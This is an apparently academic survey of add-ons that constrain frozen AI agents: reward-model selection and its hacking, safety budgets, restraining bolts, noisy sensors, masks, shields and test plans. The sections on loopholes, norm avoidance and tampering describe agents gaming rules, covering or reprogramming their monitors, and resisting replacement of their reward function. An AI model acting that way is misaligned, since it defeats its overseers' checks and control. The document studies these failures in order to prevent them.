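A reward model only approximates what its owner wants, and choosing the highest-scoring of several answers tends to pick ones it has overrated. Suppose its ranking is reliable except among the 5% of answers it scores highest. A single answer falls in that group 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 16 does so 56% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 50 does so 92% of the time. An error that rarely affects a single answer can therefore affect most of the answers the add-on returns.

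Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under common conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The last case is usually called *reward hacking*. They produced this case with 60,000 answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, by reversing the reward model's ranking at the top of its range.

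They also tested reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on preferences from a larger reward model, which they treated as the ground truth. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement between people. Hacking appeared in some runs even though they had not built in a flaw at the top. In others, the small model's scores conflicted with the larger one's so consistently that it was best not to use the small model.

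They propose three remedies:

- **Soft best-of-n** chooses among the n answers at random, with probabilities that rise with the score. A setting controls how strongly it favours the highest one.
- **Best-of-Poisson** draws n itself at random for each prompt, so the owner has to tune only the average number of samples.
- **HedgeTune** finds the setting at which the true reward peaks, for either of these methods or for ordinary best-of-n.

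In the Pythia experiment, when the rankings disagreed only on the top 5%, a well-tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. But HedgeTune needs true scores for a sample of answers. An owner can get these from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use, but not from the flawed reward model.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also rose and then fell as they drew more samples, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Their remedy, *InferenceTimePessimism*, accepts or rejects sampled answers to limit how far the result can drift from the base model. Its accuracy did not drop as the number of samples grew, and they prove that this holds in general. The owner still has to choose how tight the limit should be.

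No selection method can fully make up for a poor reward model. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method falls short of a good policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers and C measures how rare the good policy's answers are. If the good policy always gives an answer that the base model gives once in 100 tries, C is 100. With a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss can be 0.25. The average error is a poor guide here because rare answers contribute little to it, even if the reward model is badly wrong about them.

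Token-by-token methods can produce incoherent text. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) scores a token by how much more likely it is under a fine-tuned model than under the original. Words that grammar requires are likely under both models, so they score low, and always choosing the highest-scoring token typically produces broken text. The method therefore chooses only among tokens that are reasonably likely under the fine-tuned model. *LLMdoctor* (2026) lowered the strength of ARGS from 1.5 to 0.4 in experiments that used it to guide a stronger model, because the text otherwise became incoherent.

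### A safety budget as extra state

All the add-ons so far supply only a reward. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes *InferenceGuard*, which also supplies extra state. A cost model assigns costs to unsafe passages, and InferenceGuard records how much of a fixed budget is left. Without discounting, an answer that starts with a budget of 10 and incurs costs of 4 and 3 has 3 left. If the budget runs out, the answer receives a large penalty.

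The remaining budget acts as a monitor state and is given to a small value model, not to the frozen language model. The value model also reads the language model's internal activations and predicts whether the finished answer will stay within budget. A search then generates several continuations, keeps the most promising and repeats. The remaining budget can in principle be computed from the text, but supplying it directly means the value model doesn't have to compute it.

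Ji and colleagues tested this on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The share of answers that stayed within budget was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B. The proof that the method is "almost surely safe" assumes an optimal policy, which a limited search does not always find. The same cost model defines the budget and measures the result, so an unsafe passage that it misses counts as safe.

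Several other add-ons, tested for comparison, used a fixed penalty per unit of cost. Their average costs were reasonable, but they often exceeded the budget on individual answers and held back answers that were already safe. ARGS mostly stayed within budget by writing very short answers. The extra state did not help methods that choose one token at a time, because it had no influence until the budget ran out, and by then they could not go back to earlier tokens.

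### Agents that act over many steps

The evidence is thinner for agents whose choices have consequences outside the text. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues added ethical goals to frozen agents that play text-based adventure games. The agents are not language models in the usual sense. They were trained by reinforcement learning to choose from a list of actions and score points. A classifier estimates whether each action involves, say, killing or deception, and the add-on mixes its preferences with the agent's:

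new probability = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The table gives averages over ten games. Violations are scaled so that an agent playing at random scores 100. Each steered agent avoided one type of harm, and the row for steered agents averages over all of them.

| Agent | Points | All ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained for points, no add-on | 29.7 | 162 |
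| Trained with penalties for harm | 27.7 | 106 |
| Add-on with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Add-on with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

With α = 0.5, the add-on cut deception, the harm it targeted, from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the agent trained with penalties. But the penalty-trained agent kept 93% of its points, while the add-on left only about a fifth of the original agent's lead over random play. The formula helps to explain the loss. With α = 0.5, the classifier, which doesn't account for points, in effect determines the action half the time. Even so, a harmful action to which the agent originally gave a probability of 0.7 keeps at least 0.35. Multiplying the probabilities, as controlled decoding does, could suppress harmful actions further while preserving the agent's preferences among harmless ones.

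Researchers have also used reward models to guide language models that call tools, such as search engines or booking systems. *AgentRM* (2025) applies best-of-n to complete runs and also searches step by step. Selecting among complete runs is awkward when tools have real effects, because comparing 16 runs of a booking task could mean making 16 bookings. According to *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a reward at the end is often too sparse to guide long tasks, which need accurate scores for individual steps.

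In *Choosing Before Acting*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) score each tool call before the agent makes it. In their system, CITA, the language model proposes several calls and a value model picks the one most likely to lead to success. On Toolathlon, a benchmark with about 13.5 calls per task, CITA completed 48% of tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 33% for the best earlier method. In a preliminary analysis, 76% of failed runs still could not be rescued after the researchers undid the last four steps, which supports judging calls in advance.

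CITA does not update the language model during use, but Li and colleagues had already trained that model with the same value model, so the result does not show how the value model would affect an agent trained without it. The value model also predicts success at the user's task and does not enforce a separate rule. *QLASS* (2025), which guides language agents in simulated households and science experiments, is also designed to improve performance on the original task. These studies do not test whether a similar add-on could make a frozen tool-using agent follow a new rule over a dozen calls, or whether the agent would need a monitor state for facts that its tools do not report.

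## Testing the add-on: faulty sensors, loopholes and broken rules

A robot may serve beer to minors even if its owner has written a correct rule against it and attached a large penalty. The monitor's sensors may be wrong, or the robot may find a way around the rule or interfere with the monitor. It may also break the rule because doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. These failures look different in a test and need different remedies.

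### Sensor errors

An automaton can track a rule only if the monitor knows which fluents are true. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* calls this assumption unrealistic because robot sensors are rarely perfect.

Even a small error rate adds up over an episode. Suppose the monitor's detector for "a minor is receiving alcohol" is wrong on 2% of steps, the errors are independent, and no minor receives any alcohol. The probability of at least one false event in an episode of 50 steps is

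1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

To reduce this to 1%, the detector could be wrong on only about one step in 5,000.

The automaton for the party rule can never leave its failure state, so after one false event the robot cannot earn the reward for the rest of the evening. The robot may also behave unpredictably from then on. In the 2019 experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues restarted the episode whenever the automaton reached its failure state, so their robot never practised acting in that state.

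The resets that Neufeld and colleagues added to their bolts limit the damage, because a false event then adds one penalty instead of spoiling the whole evening. With the same detector, a real violation triggers the penalty 98% of the time and a harmless step 2% of the time. On average, a violation is therefore penalized more than a harmless step by 96% of the full penalty, so an owner can compensate by making the penalty slightly larger.

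The monitor could also wait for three positive readings in a row. If errors are independent, this lowers the chance of a false event in 50 steps from 64% to less than 0.04%, but the monitor would miss any hand-over that takes fewer than three steps. Waiting also doesn't help with persistent errors. A camera that misclassifies a tall 15-year-old as an adult will probably do so all evening, so the owner needs a different source of information, such as a guest list.

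When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector is accurate. If a minor receives alcohol on one step in 1,000, and the detector is right 98% of the time whether or not this happens, only about 5% of its alarms are correct. A monitor could therefore report a probability for each of its states instead of a single state. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) describes such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent must act without knowing the full state.

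If the rule itself has to be learned from unreliable detections, the owner can use Prob-IRM, which learns a reward machine and gives more weight to recordings with little uncertainty. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac (2026) reports that agents using Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines, and better than agents with recurrent neural networks as memory.

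### The noisy restraining bolt

Verma, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Perfect Observability is a Myth*, adapted the restraining bolt to unreliable sensors. Their bolt has a classifier for each fluent, which estimates the probability that the fluent is true. At each step, the bolt does the following:

1. It treats every fluent with a probability of at least 0.5 as true and moves the automaton accordingly.
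2. It subtracts a fixed cost for each fluent in that transition whose probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9.
3. It adds the usual reward if the automaton has reached an accepting state.

The penalty is normally smaller than the reward. If the reward is 10 and the penalty is 3, for example, the agent earns 10 for satisfying the rule where the bolt can clearly detect it and 7 where detection is uncertain. The agent therefore learns to follow the rule in ways the bolt can clearly detect.

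Verma and colleagues tested this on Breakout and on a 6-by-6 grid where the agent had to reach a green square. Both the agent and the bolt took images as input.

| Rule | Algorithms that learned it | Average reward | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the edge of the grid | PPO, A2C, DQN | 64–79 | 92–94 |
| Avoid the top right corner | A2C, DQN | 79–81 | 82 |
| Visit the top right corner only once | PPO, A2C | 75–78 | 92 |
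| Visit one of two corners once and avoid the other | A2C | 78 | 92 |
| Breakout: clear the left column | None (only DQN tested) | −240 | Not given |

The rule about two corners shows the effect of the cost. The classifier for the bottom left corner never gave a probability above 0.87, while the one for the top right corner worked perfectly. The agent chose the top right, although either corner would have earned it the same reward for satisfying the rule.

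This evidence is modest because Verma and colleagues judged by eye whether the agents had followed the rules. They also report no runs of an ordinary bolt with the same classifiers, so it is unclear how much the cost helped. The bolt also commits to a single automaton state, so a false event assigned a probability of 0.6 still moves the automaton to the wrong state. If the rule is a ban, the agent can even gain by breaking it where the bolt's sensors are weakest, because the bolt ignores any fluent with a probability below 0.5.

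### Following the letter of the rule

One of the formulas in that experiment contains a loophole. Verma and colleagues express "visit the top right corner only once" as

◇(t ∧ ◯¬◇t)

where t is true when the agent is in the corner. This requires a visit with no later visits. An agent that visits the corner three times and then leaves also satisfies it, because its last visit meets the condition. The party rule avoids this problem by applying the condition to every delivery: □(drink → ¬◯◇drink).

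Other loopholes come from how the fluents are defined. If *alcohol* is true only when the robot hands a guest a drink, the robot can put a beer on the table in front of a child without breaking the rule. Agents may also stall to collect rewards for compliance, or avoid the situation that triggers a norm, for instance by never serving minors. The violation count is then zero, so the owner has to check other changes in behavior, such as the share of deliveries that go to minors. If that share was 30% before the rule and zero afterwards, the robot has learned to ignore them.

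### Triggering an exception on purpose

Exceptions create another kind of loophole. Suppose a minor may have a shandy if the juice has run out, and shandies are quicker for the robot to deliver. The robot could give all the juice to adults first and then serve shandy to the minors without breaking any rules.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, uses the term *norm avoidance* for deliberately getting into situations where an exception to a rule applies. The thesis compares this to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners could go outside. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it to protect itself. Eating ghosts earns points, so the agent gains by seeking out orange ghosts.

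In the thesis, an exception *defeats* a norm. An agent that then does what the norm normally forbids is *non-compliant* but commits no violation. A non-compliant step counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has one of these excuses:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and the agent has no compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm while taking a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path to that goal would have defeated the norm.

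As written, the formal definition requires both excuses at once. This is probably a mistake, because the excuses describe different causes and either one is enough in the thesis's test cases.

To prevent norm avoidance, the agent learns separate Q-values for violations, defeated norms, non-compliance, goals and reward. The agent is *responsible* for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. The values for violations, defeats and non-compliance use the worst step on a path instead of the sum of all steps, because a norm can stay defeated for many steps and summing them would make longer paths look worse.

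Alcaraz proposes three ways to rank the objectives:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent is responsible for defeating, and finally maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two objectives before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, then minimising all remaining non-compliance.
- **Lex-O** uses the same order as Lex-C but excuses the agent if it defeated the norm on the best path to a goal and expected to commit no violations and comply fully on the way.

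The thesis tests them on six small examples. The table shows which agents behaved correctly.

| Situation | Correct behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road, with no detour | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same obstacle, with a detour | Take the detour | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| An energy system may buy from the grid only if it has used less shared energy than it needs | Use the normal amount and don't buy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
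| Same system, but it can give shared energy to neighbours | Share energy, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same tram at a busy stop | Wait for passengers, then shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The six examples cover every combination of three factors: who defeated the norm, whether a compliant path exists, and whether the agent has another goal. They show that the rankings work as intended, but each example has only a few states and actions with predictable results. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to label the goals. When outcomes are uncertain, these strict rankings have the same drawback as the ranking that kept the self-driving car in its garage. Alcaraz suggests thresholds as a remedy.

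An owner can check for norm avoidance without any of these methods by recording how often each exception applies. If the juice runs out at 5% of parties with the base agent and 60% with the new one, the robot is probably causing the shortage.

### Tampering with the monitor

The robot's actions can affect the monitor's cameras, its program and its connection to the robot, because these are part of the same world as the guests and glasses. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses when an agent has a reason to interfere in this way.

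They define an *instrumental goal* as an event that the agent can cause and that increases the reward it receives. To find such goals, they draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if it lies on a path from an action to a reward. For the party robot, there are three such paths:

- action → what happens to the guests → sensor readings → extra reward
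- action → condition of the sensors → sensor readings → extra reward
- action → the monitor's program → extra reward

The owner wants the robot to avoid the −5 penalty only through its effect on the guests. But if standing in front of the camera also prevents the penalty, an agent that maximises reward has no reason to prefer not serving the beer.

Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world to show how an agent can interfere with its reward program. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area and leave rocks out, so its reward is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. The grid also has tiles that switch the value of each type of object between −1 and 1. The agent gets the most reward by setting both values to 1 and then bringing both diamonds and rocks to the goal area.

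The restraining bolt's separate sensors give the agent more incentive to tamper with what the bolt observes. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to act. This reason disappears when the two use different observations. The party robot doesn't use the bolt's camera, so covering it wouldn't make it harder for the robot to act.

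The diagram can prove that an agent has no reason to tamper, but not that an agent will tamper, because the agent must also be able to discover the opportunity. A robot that learns in a simulator where nothing can block the bolt's camera will not learn to block it, but one that keeps learning at real parties might learn to by accident. Everitt and colleagues wrote that agents mostly lacked the ability to tamper in serious ways, which is no longer a safe assumption for the most capable systems.

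They also describe designs that remove the incentive to tamper. An agent can evaluate its plans with its *current* reward function, so reprogramming the monitor would earn it no extra reward. But if the agent also considers how a different reward function would change its future behaviour, it has a reason to protect the current one, even from an owner who wants to replace the bolt. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to resist or to tamper, provided the reward depends only on the state of the world and the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce agents that ignore these changes, while some variants of Sarsa, the type of algorithm used in the 2019 bolt experiments, may produce agents that consider them.

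To protect the sensors, a designer can base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw readings. This doesn't suit the party robot, which has no beliefs about anyone's age. Such designs also require changes to the agent that the owner of a finished robot usually can't make. The owner can still mount the camera out of reach and run the monitor on a computer the robot cannot access, so that the robot's actions can't affect either one. A penalty for a blocked camera is weaker protection, because the robot may block the camera anyway and accept the penalty.

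### A penalty is a price

Even with perfect sensors and no loopholes, the robot can gain by breaking a rule if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. Suppose the base reward includes a bonus of 8 for serving a whole table within a minute, and the last guest at the table is a minor waiting for a beer. With a penalty of 5, the robot gains 3 by serving the beer. If no table in training offered such a bonus, the owner would have had no reason to think 5 was too small.

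Violations are also likely during training, because the agent has to explore. With the 2019 exploration rate of 0.2 and six possible actions, a robot holding a beer beside a child would hand it over at random on about 3% of steps. De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee compliance during or after training.

An action mask makes forbidden actions unavailable instead of penalizing them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, uses "shield" for any module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. The shield can be a mask if the agent has a fixed list of actions. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, it can replace an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. An agent that is still learning should then learn from the action it carried out, not the one it first chose. The textbook also describes *recovery policies*, which take over when the agent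 is likely to enter an unsafe state.

### Preemptive restraining bolts

A mask for the party rule has to depend on who has already had a drink. In *Preemptive Restraining Bolts*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues therefore combine masks with temporal logic. Their bolt has one formula per action, and the agent may take an action only if that action's formula is true. Like the original bolt, it can use fluents that the agent's sensors don't detect.

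The formulas are in *pure-past* temporal logic, which refers only to the present and the past:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ⊖p (yesterday) | p was true at the previous step. |
| p S q (since) | q was true now or earlier, and p has been true at every step after that. |
| ◆p (once) | p is true now or was true at some earlier step. |

For serving food to a guest, the formula is

holding_food ∧ ¬◆served_food

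The monitor doesn't have to search the whole history. "Once served" is true now if the guest is receiving food now or if "once served" was true at the previous step. The "since" operator works similarly:

p S q = q ∨ (p ∧ ⊖(p S q))

The monitor therefore needs only the current fluents and one bit from the previous step for each part of the formula. The number of bits is proportional to the formula's size, so the number of monitor states is at most singly exponential in that size, compared with doubly exponential for the original bolt. This makes little difference for the party rule, whose automaton was already singly exponential.

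In the full party version, the robot may serve only if it is beside a guest who hasn't yet had that type of item. If the item is alcoholic, the guest must also be an adult. The bolt gives no extra reward. Since the robot can no longer serve a guest the same type of item twice, the base reward for each delivery leads it to serve the remaining guests, as long as it can learn with the monitor's bits as additional input.

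Their other example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never be full or empty, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The formula for opening it is

level ≤ 93 ∧ (closed → ⊖closed ∧ ⊖⊖closed)

The limit of 93 follows from the flow rates. Once the valve is open, it must stay open for three seconds, during which the level can rise by 6 litres to 99. Similarly, the agent may close the valve only at 4 litres or more, because the level can fall by 3 litres before the valve may be opened again.

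The formulas can still leave the agent with no permitted action if its only actions are "open" and "close". Suppose it opens the valve at 93 litres and the level is 95 a second later. It can't choose "open" because the level is above 93, and it can't choose "close" because the valve has been open for only a second. Anyone who writes a mask should check that every reachable situation permits at least one action, such as leaving the valve alone.

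Varricchione and colleagues compared preemptive and ordinary bolts on the party task, using the 2019 learning algorithm and settings. Over 4,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the agent with the preemptive bolt learned faster, probably because it wasted no time on forbidden deliveries. They show this only as a graph, and the agent with the ordinary bolt also received extra rewards, so the comparison is better evidence of how soon each agent settled than of which one served guests better.

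A later paper, *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024), proves that an agent trained with such a mask can learn any optimal policy that satisfies the constraints. In the earlier paper's proof, the agent receives the truth value of every part of the formulas, including the fluents. This avoids the hidden-fluent problem in the 2019 theorem if those values and the agent's own state are enough to predict what happens next.

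### What masks need

A mask is only as reliable as its fluents. Suppose a frozen policy keeps trying to give a child a beer, and the age detector independently misses the child on 2% of steps. After 50 attempts, there is again a 64% chance that the child has the beer. A policy that has learned not to try is safer than one that relies on the mask every time, so it can make sense to use both a penalty and a mask.

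A mask must also block actions that make a later violation unavoidable. With pure-past formulas, a person works out the limits in advance, as with the 93 litres. Shields in the narrower sense calculate these limits from a model of the environment, treating the task as a game the agent must be able to win whatever happens. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates this for small grid worlds, including one with slippery ground beside lava. The software generates the model, calculates the risk of each action in each state, and passes the agent a mask at every training step.

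No such model is available for a real party. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns ranges for the unknown transition probabilities and blocks any policy that could be unsafe given those ranges. The guarantee holds with high confidence during both training and use, and the shield becomes less restrictive as the learned model improves. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) handles sensor errors by considering sets of states the agent might be in. It needs a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment but not of the sensors, and the shield's size grows exponentially with the number of classes the sensors distinguish.

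For continuous actions, *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) finds that masks can help PPO learn faster and reach better policies, but notes that identifying the permitted actions can be a major challenge. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that methods for discrete actions don't transfer easily to continuous ones, or vice versa.

If the owner doesn't know in advance which actions are allowed, the agent may have to learn the mask. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) argues against treating permission as just another reward, because whether an action is allowed is fixed, while rewards vary randomly. A single refusal shows that an action is forbidden, but an agent that averages it with noisy rewards may try the action many more times.

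Even a perfect mask does not give the agent a goal. A robot with no reward for reaching the far side of the room can stand still without breaking any rule.

### A test plan

Before attaching the add-on, the owner should record how the base agent performs at a few hundred simulated parties. Running the new agent with the same guests and layouts then shows how much the rule reduces performance. If the robot used to deliver 20 items per party and the rule now forbids 4 of them, a fall to 16 is reasonable, but a fall to 8 suggests that the robot is stalling or avoiding guests. The base agent's recordings also provide a baseline for how often the robot serves minors and how often exceptions apply.

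A second monitor should count the violations. It needs its own sensors and program, and the agent must not have trained on its rewards. In a simulator, it can read the guests' true ages directly. At a real party, a person can review video. If the original monitor reports far fewer violations than the second one, the cause is probably sensor errors or tampering. An automatic second monitor with the 2% error rate would raise false alarms in about 190 of 300 episodes without violations, if each lasted 50 steps, so a person would have to check its alarms.

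The next test is to switch off parts of the add-on:

- **The extra reward.** If the policy is frozen and doesn't plan with the reward, nothing should change. If the agent is still learning, it may gradually return to its old behaviour.
- **The monitor state.** If the robot keeps receiving "nothing yet", it will probably serve the same guest repeatedly. The owner needs to know this before a cable comes loose, and may want the robot to stop when the signal disappears.
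- **The mask.** *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* suggests that a shield used in training may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. This is risky if the agent never tried the forbidden actions, because it then has no experience that discourages them.

The owner should also test situations that were missing from training. For example, guests might swap seats, the juice might run out, someone might stand in front of the camera, or a violation might earn an unusually large base reward. These tests should include many opportunities to break the rule, since a party without minors cannot test the alcohol ban.

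If 300 independent episodes contain no violation, the owner can be 95% confident that violations occur in no more than about 1% of episodes. The reason is that an agent with a true rate of 1% would pass all 300 with a probability of only

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The upper limit on the violation rate after n clean episodes is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean episodes. If one of the 300 episodes contains a violation, the limit rises to about 1.6%. If the second monitor detects only 80% of episodes with violations, the limit for 300 apparently clean episodes is 1.25%.

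The calculation applies only to parties like those in the test, and the episodes must be independent. Replaying one party 300 times with a deterministic robot and simulator provides no more evidence than playing it once. If the owner finds a violation and retrains the robot, the count starts again from zero, preferably with parties the robot did not encounter in training.
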